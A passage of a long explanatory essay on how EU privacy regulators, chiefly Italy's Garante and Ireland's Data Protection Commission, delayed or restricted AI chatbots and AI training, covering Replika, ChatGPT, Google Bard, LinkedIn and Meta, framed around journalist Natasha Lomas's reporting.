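# Natasha Lomas on European privacy regulators and the delays to AI chatbots and AI training

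## Who Natasha Lomas is and how EU privacy law can hold up an AI product

Natasha Lomas is a technology journalist who reported from Europe for TechCrunch, a US news site about startups, from 2012 to 2025. She then became technology editor of Euractiv, a Brussels-based outlet that covers EU politics. While she was at TechCrunch, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018, and chatbots that run on large language models arrived later. Regulators have used the GDPR to slow down several of these chatbots, although it was not written with them in mind. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) lists Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn among the companies that delayed or suspended generative AI plans in the EU during 2024 because of regulators' inquiries into how they trained their models.

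Three episodes from Lomas's time at TechCrunch show how such delays happen. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika from using Italian users' personal data (Pollina and Coulter, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, 2023). In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sent it a list of questions, according to the DPC's account in The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' posts, a week after the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, according to AFP's *Meta pauses AI plans in Europe after privacy complaints* (2024).

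All three disputes were about timing as much as privacy. A company can settle its legal position before it puts people's data into a product, or it can launch and answer objections later. Regulators have to decide how hard to press companies to settle the legal questions first.

### The reporter and the reporting

Lomas reviewed smartphones for CNET UK and spent more than five years covering business technology at silicon.com before joining TechCrunch in September 2012, according to the short biography in Brandknew's *Natasha Lomas*. The biography is weak evidence for the exact month, but a Raspberry Pi blog post by Upton (2013) places Lomas at TechCrunch by the following April. Lomas's beat widened from gadgets to policy. The Org's *Natasha Lomas* lists her interests as tech policy, privacy and data protection, AI and algorithmic accountability, and the speaker biography in MWC Barcelona's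 *Natasha Lomas* adds startups and the regulation of platform power.

Lomas's job at TechCrunch ended in 2025. Regent, a private equity firm, bought the site from Yahoo that March, and around ten European staff then lost their jobs, as Waugh (2025) reported in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*. By mid-June Lomas had announced her new job at Euractiv, and Silicon Canals' *Adieu TechCrunch Europe* confirms that she took it up. Whether she still holds it in December 2026 is unclear. Undated biographies from MWC Barcelona and Resilience Media, a publication that lists her as an editor-at-large, describe the Euractiv job in the present tense. The Org's profile, also undated, gives her Euractiv title at the top but lists the job among her previous ones.

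Unless a byline settles who wrote a story, the credit belongs to TechCrunch rather than to Lomas. When Gizmodo repeated the DPC's comments about Bard in June 2023, it credited TechCrunch and named no reporter. Others at TechCrunch in Europe could have covered these subjects, including Paul Sawers, a London-based senior writer whose work by then included AI. The site's June 2024 report of Meta's pause may well be a colleague's. TechCrunch was also not always first with the news. Silicon Republic traced the news of the Bard delay to Politico.

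Reporting a regulator's action also does not imply support for it. The Gizmodo article is an example. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, had told TechCrunch that the regulator had seen no supporting documents for Bard and that the chatbot "will not now launch this week". Google told Gizmodo that it had always meant to launch after talking to regulators. TechCrunch established the DPC's position by obtaining and publishing Doyle's statement. Whether the DPC was right is a matter of law and judgement, and readers cannot infer the reporter's view from the choice of subject. In the leaving statement that Waugh reprinted, Lomas said in her own name that the effects of digital technology are "unevenly and even sharply felt", and that this makes reporting on it "vital work". This general view is a reason to watch regulators and companies closely, and someone who holds it could think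 a given order wise or foolish.

### Why a chatbot falls under privacy law

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, and both terms are very broad. In the glossary of its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission defines personal data as any information about a living person who is "either identified or identifiable". Processing means doing practically anything with that data, including collecting, storing, combining, consulting and erasing it.

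A chatbot meets that definition as soon as someone opens an account and types. Replika asked new users for a name and an email address, as IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* notes, and then adapted its personality to what they told it about their lives. People confide things to such a chatbot that they would not put in a form, and some of these, such as details of health or sex life, belong to special categories of data for which the GDPR sets extra conditions. The company may also use conversations for purposes other than replying. Google had people review Bard conversations to improve the product, and by the EU launch users could refuse this.

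Training raises the issue earlier and on a larger scale. A language model learns from an enormous body of text. If that text includes social media posts, it includes names, opinions, family news and remarks about other people, who may not have an account. The GDPR still applies to published posts, and a company that copies them into a training set is processing personal data even if no employee reads them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities agree common positions, said that whether a finished model still contains personal data had to be judged case by case.

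A European Commission proposal to amend the GDPR would have narrowed the law's scope by revising the definition of personal data, but a leaked compromise text among the member states dropped that revision, according to a Euractiv story that techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* summarised in February 2026.

### Legal grounds and the right to object

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. The Article lists six grounds, three of which matter for commercial AI.

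Consent is the most familiar legal basis. It must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must actively signal it, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company can use the data only after the person opts in. The person can also withdraw consent later, which is awkward for a model developer because removing a post's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the post from a database.

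A company can instead rely on a contract with the user if the processing is necessary to perform that contract. A chatbot company has to process a user's message to reply to it. It is much harder to argue that training a later model is necessary to answer the user's question. The contract must also be valid. In the Replika case, the Garante held that the company could not rely on "a contract that the minor is unable to conclude" (translation by the law firm DAC Beachcroft).

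The remaining ground is legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), which most developers would like to use for training. The company must have a genuine interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, with particular care for children. The ground is attractive because the company does not have to ask anyone first. The objection is that the company does the weighing itself, and a regulator may not review the result until much later. The Commission's proposed amendments include an Article 88c, which would write legitimate interests for AI training into the law. According to techUK, the privacy authorities replied in a non-binding opinion that the new article would clarify little in practice.

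People whose data a company uses on this ground have a right under Article 21 to object for reasons relating to their "particular situation". The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right is absolute only for direct marketing. A company can also choose to honour every objection, which creates an opt-out where it uses the data unless the person says no.

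Many people never respond, and a company that relies on consent leaves their data out, while one that relies on legitimate interests includes it. Much then depends on whether the notice reached them and the objection form worked.

### The impact assessment, and the licence that does not exist

Article 35 also requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if the processing uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to individuals, and set out the measures that will reduce those risks.

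The law requires a company to carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high, but it does not require the company to file every assessment with a regulator and wait for approval, although a regulator can demand to see one. CPO Magazine's report on Bard could be misread as describing an application for approval, because it said the DPC had told Google to file an impact assessment "as required by regional privacy laws". Article 36 makes an exception if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's precautions. The company must then consult the authority before processing begins, and the authority has eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice.

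The GDPR does not require a chatbot to obtain a general licence before launch. A company may launch one on the strength of its own legal analysis, whereas a new medicine cannot be sold in the EU until a public authority has authorised it. The DPC describes the GDPR as a principled law that lets organisations devise their own procedures as long as they follow its basic principles. When a regulator is reported to be "blocking" a launch, it has usually either asked questions that the company chose to answer before launching, or used a specific power to stop specific data processing.

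### Which regulator acts

A service such as Bard reaches users in every EU country, and each country has at least one data protection authority. Article 56 avoids some thirty parallel cases by giving the main role to a lead authority, the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Google that is the DPC, because the company's regional headquarters are in Dublin. The DPC is also the lead authority for most of the large US technology firms, as Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy*.

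The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if they object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB decides. But the lead authority runs the case and talks to the company, so the pace of enforcement against a few very large firms depends heavily on one office in a small country.

None of this helps a company with no EU establishment. The GDPR still applies if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, but the company has no lead authority. Each national authority can act on its own territory, so the company may face several regulators instead of one. Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, was in this position. Italy's Garante could act against it without waiting for the Irish regulator or any other. *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent* quotes the Garante's order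 as covering users "in the Italian territory". OpenAI was in a similar position when the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

### From questions to a ban

The mildest way for a regulator to delay a product is to ask the company questions about it. The DPC calls this supervision, a voluntary process, separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies bring it their plans and it tries to influence the design before any processing begins. Google told the DPC in May 2023 that it meant to launch Bard in the EU in June, the DPC sent detailed questions, and Google paused the launch without being ordered to. ABC News' *Google's AI model faces European Union scrutiny from privacy watchdog* quotes the DPC as saying that Meta's decision a year later "followed intensive engagement" with the regulator. How voluntary this process is in practice is debatable, since both sides know what the regulator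 can do if the talks fail.

A regulator can open a formal inquiry, as the DPC did in September 2024 over Google's use of personal data in developing its PaLM 2 model. An inquiry alone does not require the company to stop what it is doing, but it can end in a fine. For the most serious breaches, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 58 lets an authority demand information, warn a company that planned processing would probably break the law, reprimand it, or order it to comply. Under Article 58(2)(f), the authority can also limit processing temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban. The Garante used this power in its Replika order. The order formally restricted the use of data rather than the software, but that distinction hardly matters for a chatbot, which cannot hold a conversation without processing what the user types. The Garante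 later described the measure as "the blocking of the application".

If a company has a lead authority, regulators in other countries must normally work through it. Article 66 makes an exception for emergencies. An authority that considers it must act urgently to protect people's rights can adopt provisional measures, but these apply only in its own territory and for no more than three months. It must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the Commission, and it can ask the EDPB for an urgent decision if it thinks final measures are needed. The Garante's order against Luka was urgent, but it did not require this procedure because Luka had no lead authority.

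Under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the DPC can also ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when it sees an urgent need. It did so in August 2024 against X, which was using the public posts of European users to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of the data, and the court dismissed the proceedings without ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

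## The case for stopping a product at once: Italy and Replika

On 2 February 2023 the Garante restricted Replika's use of personal data in Italy with immediate effect. Two months later, on 6 April, it sent Luka detailed questions about how the service worked, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025). Whether it was right to impose the restriction before sending those questions depends mostly on what Replika offered and who could use it.

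Luka released Replika in November 2017. Users create a virtual companion, choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and talk to it by text or voice. Luka promoted it as a way to calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that the company claimed 2 million users by March 2023, 250,000 of them paying. Users could pay $69.99 a year to make the companion a romantic partner and call it on the phone.

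Eugenia Kuyda, then Luka's chief executive, said that most of Replika's emotional dialogue had originally been scripted, but that a model now generated 80 to 90% of the dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. Luka therefore had much less control over what a companion wrote to each user.

### What the Garante objected to

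After press reports described tests of the app, the Garante checked the sign-up process itself. In its order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), it found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were children. Luka's published age limits were also inconsistent. Both main app stores listed Replika for people over 17, while the terms of service barred only under-13s and allowed older teenagers to use it with a parent's permission.

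Without an age check, children could receive replies that the Garante called "utterly inappropriate" for their stage of development. The regulator also noted that several app store reviews complained of sexual content.

The order also concerned emotionally fragile people of any age. The Garante reasoned that a product designed to affect a person's mood can increase the risks for someone already vulnerable. This is plausible, but it was the least developed part of the order, and the Garante cited no study or injured user. In 2025 it mentioned self-harm cases reported in the foreign press but gave no details. According to the IAPP analysis of the case, three US campaign groups also complained to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 that Luka had designed Replika to foster emotional dependence, a claim that remains unproven.

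The Garante's other grounds came from more familiar privacy law. Luka's privacy policy left out essential information, particularly about its use of children's data, so the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on for each use. The only basis it could rule out was a contract with minors, who cannot validly enter into one for such a service.

These points make a strong case for stopping the product first. Luka could not tell children from adults, so the Garante could not protect children by restricting their data alone. It cited the lack of an age check as a reason for covering every user in Italy. The order leaves the rest of the argument unstated. A sexual conversation harms a child when it happens, and a fine two years later does not undo that harm, but the regulator can lift a restriction that turns out to be mistaken.

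### What Luka had to do

The restriction took effect when Luka received the order, and Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and answer the allegations. Defying the restriction carried a criminal penalty under Italy's privacy code, as well as a fine up to the GDPR's maximum. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* gives 23 February as the deadline for stopping, but the 20-day deadline applied only to the reply.

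The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an emergency rule. An order made this way lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. Luka could challenge the order in court.

### From the block to a €5 million fine

Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy, and at the end of March it asked the Garante to lift the restriction. It said it had added an age gate, which turns away anyone whose birth date shows they are under 18, and a waiting period to stop people from immediately trying another date. After a hearing on 31 May, it also offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It would sell them a romantic but non-sexual version, and the payment card would serve as a further age check.

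On 22 June 2023, 20 weeks after the order, the Garante suspended the restriction on six conditions. Luka had until 28 July to show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on every registration page, add the waiting period, and give people an easy way to exercise their data rights. Before reopening in Italy, it also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka reported in July that it had met all six conditions.

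Luka also argued that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority. The Garante rejected this for lack of evidence. Luka had given neither the name nor the address of a Dutch company, and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing. In April 2025, the Garante upheld most of the charges and fined the company €5 million. It announced the decision that May.

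The Italian regulator found that Luka's old privacy policy mentioned the service, users' consent and anything the law "otherwise authorized" as legal grounds for using data, but didn't link any of them to a particular use. The policy gave no ground for developing the language model. Luka's impact assessment cited legitimate interests for that purpose, but it was undated and unsigned, so it couldn't prove that Luka had chosen this ground before February 2023. It also lacked the supporting analysis that this ground requires.

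The privacy policy had other faults. It was only in English, did not make clear that the service was for adults, did not say how long data would be kept, and could mislead people about transfers of their data to the United States. By the time of the decision, Luka had fixed the statement of legal grounds and the age limit, but the policy was still only in English and did not give storage periods.

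The new age check was easy to get around. A child could register with a false birth date and then enter the real one in the profile without losing access. A user rejected by the age gate could try again in a private browsing window with a different email address, even an invented one. During conversations, the app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and those in the privacy policy. It had suspended the restriction in 2023 and now ordered Luka to comply rather than stop, although the IAPP analysis calls the decision a reaffirmed ban.

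The Garante dropped its original charge concerning minors' consent because Luka did not offer the service to minors and so had no duty to identify a legal ground for processing their data. None of the final infringements treated fragile adults as a separate problem either. An authority that acts within days will get some of the law wrong, but this error did not affect the central finding that Luka introduced age checks only after the order. Luka had said in 2023 that its mobile app already had an age gate, but the Garante found none in place on the date of the order.

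The decision also left open whether Luka had valid legal grounds for training its model. Luka had told the Garante that it refined the model with users' reactions and snippets of their conversations, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. According to its press release of May 2025, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into this, asking what data Luka used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymised anything. A note on the release mentions a pending appeal against the fine. Neither the inquiry nor the appeal appears to have a published outcome as of December 2026.

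### Did the order change Replika?

The order clearly led to the block in Italy, and the Garante credited it with the age gate and the first corrections that followed. But the improvement was limited. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* revisited the app about a year after a scathing first review and answered "Not really" to whether it had got any better, although this second review covered privacy in general rather than the Garante's conditions.

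The reason for the removal of erotic chat is harder to trace. The change came in early February 2023, at almost the same time as the order, and affected users far outside Italy. Travis Butterworth, a Denver leatherworker who considered himself married to his Replika, told Tong that he was devastated and did not know how to explain his grief. Other users wrote on Reddit that the change had damaged their mental health.

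Kuyda said that the change had nothing to do with Italy and that Luka had been working on the filter long before. The Decoder thought the connection was obvious. The timing supports that reading, and so does Luka's commercial reason to keep the feature. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company had emphasised sexual roleplay to raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that users had been lured with promises of sex.

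Luka's later conduct fits either account. In late March it gave erotic chat back to customers who had joined before 1 February, as *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports. A week later it presented the ban on such chat for newer users to the Garante as one of its safeguards. But the cut-off date falls one day before the order, which suggests the change was already under way, unless Luka chose the date afterwards. The order did not require a filter anywhere, and in Italy it stopped the whole service. The order may have hastened the removal of erotic chat, but the evidence does not establish that it was the cause.

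The distress still matters to the case for sudden action. The Garante wanted to protect emotionally fragile people, and some of them may depend on the product a regulator blocks. The reported suffering came from the change to the chatbot, not the Italian block, but a block also ends these relationships without warning. A regulator could reduce that harm by barring new users at once and giving adults notice, but only if the company could tell who was an adult, which Luka could not do.

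### Objections to the order

Replika had been available for more than five years, and the GDPR had applied for most of that time, so the regulator could arguably have waited two more weeks to hear from Luka. The Garante's defenders can answer that the evidence was recent, that generated replies had made the product less predictable, and that a late start is no reason to leave children exposed. These points justify acting in February 2023, but they are less convincing as reasons for not hearing Luka first. Luka reported an age gate within two months of the order, and a warning with a short deadline might have achieved the same. But Luka had a strong incentive to hurry because it had already lost its Italian users.

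The restriction also protected people in only one country, so a child in Austria or France could keep using the app. In *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, Robert Grosvenor of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal expected other European regulators to consider similar action, but the EDPB's summary of the 2025 decision, *AI*, still lists it as a national case. The reply is that the Garante could act only in Italy, and waiting for a common European measure would have left Italian children unprotected as well.

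A more fundamental complaint is that the Garante used privacy law for a child-safety problem. A perfect privacy notice would not make a sexual conversation suitable for a 12-year-old. The Garante's answer relies on data minimisation, the GDPR rule that a company may process only the data it needs. A service for adults does not need data about children, so a company that fails to keep them out breaks the rule. This reasoning gives regulators a sound basis for demanding age checks, but little help in deciding what a chatbot may write to a lonely adult.

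Lawmakers can regulate chatbot conversations directly. From 1 January 2027, chatbots in New York may not pretend to have emotions when talking to minors, according to *Chatbot, i ragazzi consegnano lacrime e tristezza a una macchina* (Cavalli, 2026). The Garante had no such rule in 2023, and it still uses the GDPR against companion chatbots. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, which admits minors, €158,000 over its privacy information, a late impact assessment and weak protection for children, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

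### The same method against ChatGPT

Italy's case against ChatGPT began in the same way, but a court later annulled the fine. On 30 March 2023 the Garante restricted OpenAI's use of Italian users' data, ten days after a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also cited concerns about legal grounds and age checks. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (2023), the lawyer Wery criticised the order as hurried and poorly reasoned. OpenAI suspended access in Italy, and on 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended the restriction, much sooner than it did for Replika. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*). Ireland's DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, and the court held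 that the Garante should then have handed the unfinished case to the DPC. The court did not annul the 2023 restriction or decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) concludes that any national authority may still act against a company until it has a recognised EU establishment, so the ruling offers Luka little help unless it can prove it has one in the Netherlands. The law firm expects the DPC to take up the unresolved allegations against OpenAI.

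## The case for raising problems before launch: Ireland and Google Bard

Replika and ChatGPT already had Italian users when the Garante restricted them. Ireland's DPC raised its concerns about Google's chatbot Bard before the EU launch, so it could ask for changes without taking a service away from anyone.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. On 10 May it dropped the waiting list and extended the service to more than 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns* quotes Google's promise, on a support page, to add others "in a way that is consistent with local regulations". Privacy law was probably one reason for leaving out the EU. Language may have been another, since Bard then worked only in English, Japanese and Korean.

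The EU launch was due in the week of 12 June. Politico first reported that Google had postponed it, as IAPP noted at the time, and the DPC also gave TechCrunch a statement. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said the DPC had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment. Google may have written an assessment without filing it, but its lead authority had no documents by which to judge the launch only days before it was due.

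Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023. According to the law firm Akin's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), Google now told users more about how it used their data and let them refuse some uses and choose whether it saved or deleted their conversations. It also promised to review the service and report to the DPC after three months in the EU.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The EU launch came 16 weeks after Bard's first release, nine weeks after the wider release in May, and about four weeks after the date Google had planned. Only the last figure measures how long Google postponed a scheduled launch.

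The DPC made no formal order, although Gizmodo's article likened the delay to Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

The four-week delay was worthwhile if the DPC's questions led to the new controls. No one in the EU lost a service they relied on, and the controls were in place from the first day Europeans could use Bard, whereas Replika had run for five years without an effective age check. It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to the DPC. Google has not published what it had planned before the DPC's questions, and it may have intended some of the changes anyway.

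### The DPC's argument for supervision

The DPC treats such talks as a central part of its work. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) argues that early contact lets the regulator find problems and recommend remedies before a company starts processing data, and that this prevents breaches and directs the regulator's resources to where they have the most effect. Those resources are limited. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million, and it oversees several of the world's largest companies. It counted 1,222 supervision engagements that year across all sectors, 498 of them with multinational technology companies.

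The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it engaged with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

The Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), submitted to an international association of privacy regulators, reports 97 recommendations for improvements before processing began. The entry says that many companies made improvements, but not how many of the 97 recommendations they adopted. The 97 cannot be compared with the 180 products because the entry describes a strategy that began in 2023.

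The same entry argues that supervision helps companies as well as users. The DPC asked the EDPB for its December 2024 opinion on AI models so that the DPC's advice would reflect a position shared by all the European authorities. A company that followed that advice would then be less likely to get a different answer from another regulator after launch.

Transparency is the most common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had a reason for saying little, for example that people who know how a fraud-detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC told companies that no later explanation can make up for information they owed people before processing began. This is also a good argument for early talks, because people who learn about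 training only after it has finished can no longer object in time.

The changes from supervision vary widely in importance. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as comparing flights or booking a restaurant. The DPC read its impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards. OpenAI then added clearer notices, including a warning that users should monitor the agent, and launched it in the EU that July. Etsy, the online marketplace, talked to the DPC about a more modest customer-support chatbot. It then put a link to a help article on the opening screen and stated in its privacy policy how long it kept transcripts. Both changes are useful, but counting recommendations gives adding a help link the same weight as leaving children's data out of a model.

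### LinkedIn's plan to train on members' data

The DPC's account of LinkedIn, which is more detailed than most, shows what supervision can change and what it leaves undecided. In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it intended to train its own generative AI models on its EU members' personal data from early November. That gave the regulator about seven months to examine the plan.

The DPC objected to several parts of the plan. It was concerned about what LinkedIn would tell members, how much data it would use, whether the data would include special categories, and what would happen to the data of users under 18. LinkedIn made these changes, as the DPC's annual report describes them:

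- It improved the notices that explained what data it would use and how members could opt out.
- It used fewer kinds of personal data and drew them from a shorter period.
- It strengthened the measures that kept under-18s' data out of training.
- It added filters to avoid collecting potentially sensitive information from certain pages and groups, including trade union content.

The last change matters because trade union membership is one of the GDPR's special categories, and a member who posts in a union's group may reveal their membership without stating it. The reduction in data also protects people who never read the notice or find the opt-out.

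LinkedIn would still use members' data unless they objected, however. The DPC wrote that it had "not approved or found compliant" this use of data, but that the changes had addressed its concerns enough that it did not need to intervene further "at present". It required LinkedIn to report on the safeguards' effectiveness within five months of starting.

The DPC uses the same wording for all its engagements, so the wording does not signal particular doubts about LinkedIn. It means the regulator has seen the plan, asked for changes and decided not to act for now. The DPC has not told LinkedIn members whether the training is lawful.

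### Private messages and AI agents

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a firmer legal position on 4 December 2026. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data that AI agents and similar tools extracted from users' private message services. After several weeks of talks, the companies gave "clear commitments" not to train on private communications.

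The DPC was concerned about how much of a user's private data an agent could reach, and about the people who correspond with that user. Friends, patients or clients who write to an email account probably do not know that the user has connected an agent to it, so an opt-out is of little use to them. The DPC called training on this data a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

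It had less success with special categories of data, such as health records. Several companies promised not to use them for training, but the DPC said its talks on this and other issues were continuing.

This is better evidence for supervision than the Bard case, because the companies dropped a planned use of data altogether. The DPC dealt with several of them at once, within weeks. But Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes that the statement does not name them. So people cannot tell whether their email provider has made the promise, and a journalist or campaigner would struggle to show that a company had broken it. The DPC says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary.

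### Objections to supervision

Supervision is voluntary, so a company can stay away, arrive late or ignore the advice. According to the DPC, Google had still given it no supporting documents for Bard in the week of the planned launch. The DPC says it does not wait for companies to come forward, and in 2025 it initiated 200 of its 352 direct engagements with technology companies. It also says it has stronger powers, and its award entry describes measures ranging from recommending a pause to obtaining court orders. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* traces the first use of its court power, against X in 2024, to supervision talks about Grok. Supervision is therefore less voluntary in practice, at least for a company that expects the DPC to use these powers.

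The secrecy of these talks is harder to defend. The DPC's annual reports describe only a handful of its 180 or so AI engagements in any detail, and the public generally sees neither the company's original plan nor its impact assessment. Google's three-month review of Bard and LinkedIn's report on its safeguards do not appear to be public either. Companies would probably disclose less if they expected publication, but that is a stronger reason to withhold trade secrets and security details than to withhold a list of recommendations after launch.

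The DPC can point to its September 2026 report on AI supervision, which it presents as a record of its actions and a guide for other companies. It also shares some material with other regulators. In 2025, it gave its EDPB colleagues a report from Meta on using facial recognition to detect scam advertisements. This lets other authorities question the DPC's judgement, but users and campaigners do not have that opportunity.

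The secrecy also makes the DPC's success difficult to measure. Nearly all the figures come from the DPC, and the figure of 97 recommendations comes from a document written to win a prize. Outsiders can check that a privacy notice has changed or that a new control works, but it is much harder for them to establish what the company would have done without the talks, or how many products launched with problems that the DPC missed. The DPC responds by citing specific changes, and the LinkedIn case is fairly persuasive because the DPC's account sets out both its concerns and the results. A published before-and-after comparison for each major product would be stronger evidence than any total.

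The most serious objection is that a product can reach millions of people before anyone has decided whether it is legal. The DPC accepts this and regards it as how the GDPR is meant to work. The law makes each company responsible for its own choices, and the law firm MHC's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the DPC as saying that early talks do not give a company "carte blanche or advance approval". Withholding approval also has a practical advantage, because a regulator that had approved a plan would find it awkward to investigate it later, when it knew more.

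When a regulator raises problems before launch, users bear the disadvantages. A company can truthfully tell them that it consulted the regulator, which sounds like approval. If the DPC or a court later finds the processing unlawful, the company will already have trained the model and may have replaced it.

### The PaLM 2 inquiry

Google's case shows how long the legal question can stay open. On 12 September 2024 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, the language model that ran Bard when it reached the EU. Google had said the model would power more than 25 products and features, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC probes Google's AI model over personal data collection*. The inquiry would examine only whether Google had met any duty to carry out an impact assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2 (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

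Fourteen months after Bard's EU launch, the DPC was investigating whether the model behind it had gone through a kind of assessment that had also been an issue in the original delay, when the DPC had not received one. The overlap is awkward for the DPC, but it does not prove that the 2023 talks failed, because running a chatbot and training a model are different uses of data, and Google could have assessed one properly and not the other. Opening an inquiry also does not mean the DPC has found a breach. But the talks over Bard plainly did not settle whether Google had prepared properly for the training.

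When the inquiry opened, Meyer observed that PaLM 2 was already out of date and that it was unclear what, if anything, Google might have to stop doing. Gemini models had replaced PaLM 2 in Google's products. Google said it would work constructively with the DPC to answer its questions. More than two years later, the DPC does not appear to have announced a decision. Its annual report for 2025 lists the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage that year, and the PaLM 2 inquiry is not among them.

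The DPC described the inquiry as part of its wider work with other European regulators on the data used to develop AI. A decision would come too late to affect PaLM 2, but it could still be useful. If it established when a developer must assess the risks of training, it would apply to later models too.

Other formal cases have been just as slow. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report* (2025) records that an inquiry into LinkedIn's targeted advertising began in August 2018 and ended in October 2024 with a €310 million fine, which LinkedIn appealed. Duball, in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, reports that an inquiry into Google's use of location data opened in 2020 and ended in September 2026 with a €403 million fine. Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, called that case further evidence of an Irish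 enforcement problem.

Even a completed inquiry may not change a company's conduct quickly. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China and ordered it to make the transfers lawful or suspend them. In November the Irish High Court paused those orders, with conditions, until it could hear TikTok's appeal. A court must also confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it. In 2025 the DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines and collected €125,000.

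These delays strengthen the practical case for supervision, since LinkedIn changed its training plan in months, whereas a formal inquiry might have taken until the 2030s. They also weaken the DPC's position in the talks. A company has less reason to accept an expensive recommendation if the likely penalty for refusing is a fine it can contest for years while still using the data.

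## The dispute over training AI on users' posts: Meta, noyb and the regulators

Google's talks with the DPC over Bard took place almost entirely in private. Meta's talks about AI training began the same way, but by June 2024 campaigners and other regulators were publicly contesting its plan.

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it wanted to train its large language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). From 22 May, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Training was due to start on 26 June.

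On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, including Ireland, and asked the authorities to use the GDPR's emergency procedure before that date. Meta published a defence of its plan on 10 June, met the DPC on 13 June and paused the training the next day.

### What caused the pause

The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) attributes the pause to the regulator's talks with the company. In its statement on the pause, noyb (2024) instead said that the DPC had at first approved the plan, then made a "U-turn" under pressure from the complaints and other regulators.

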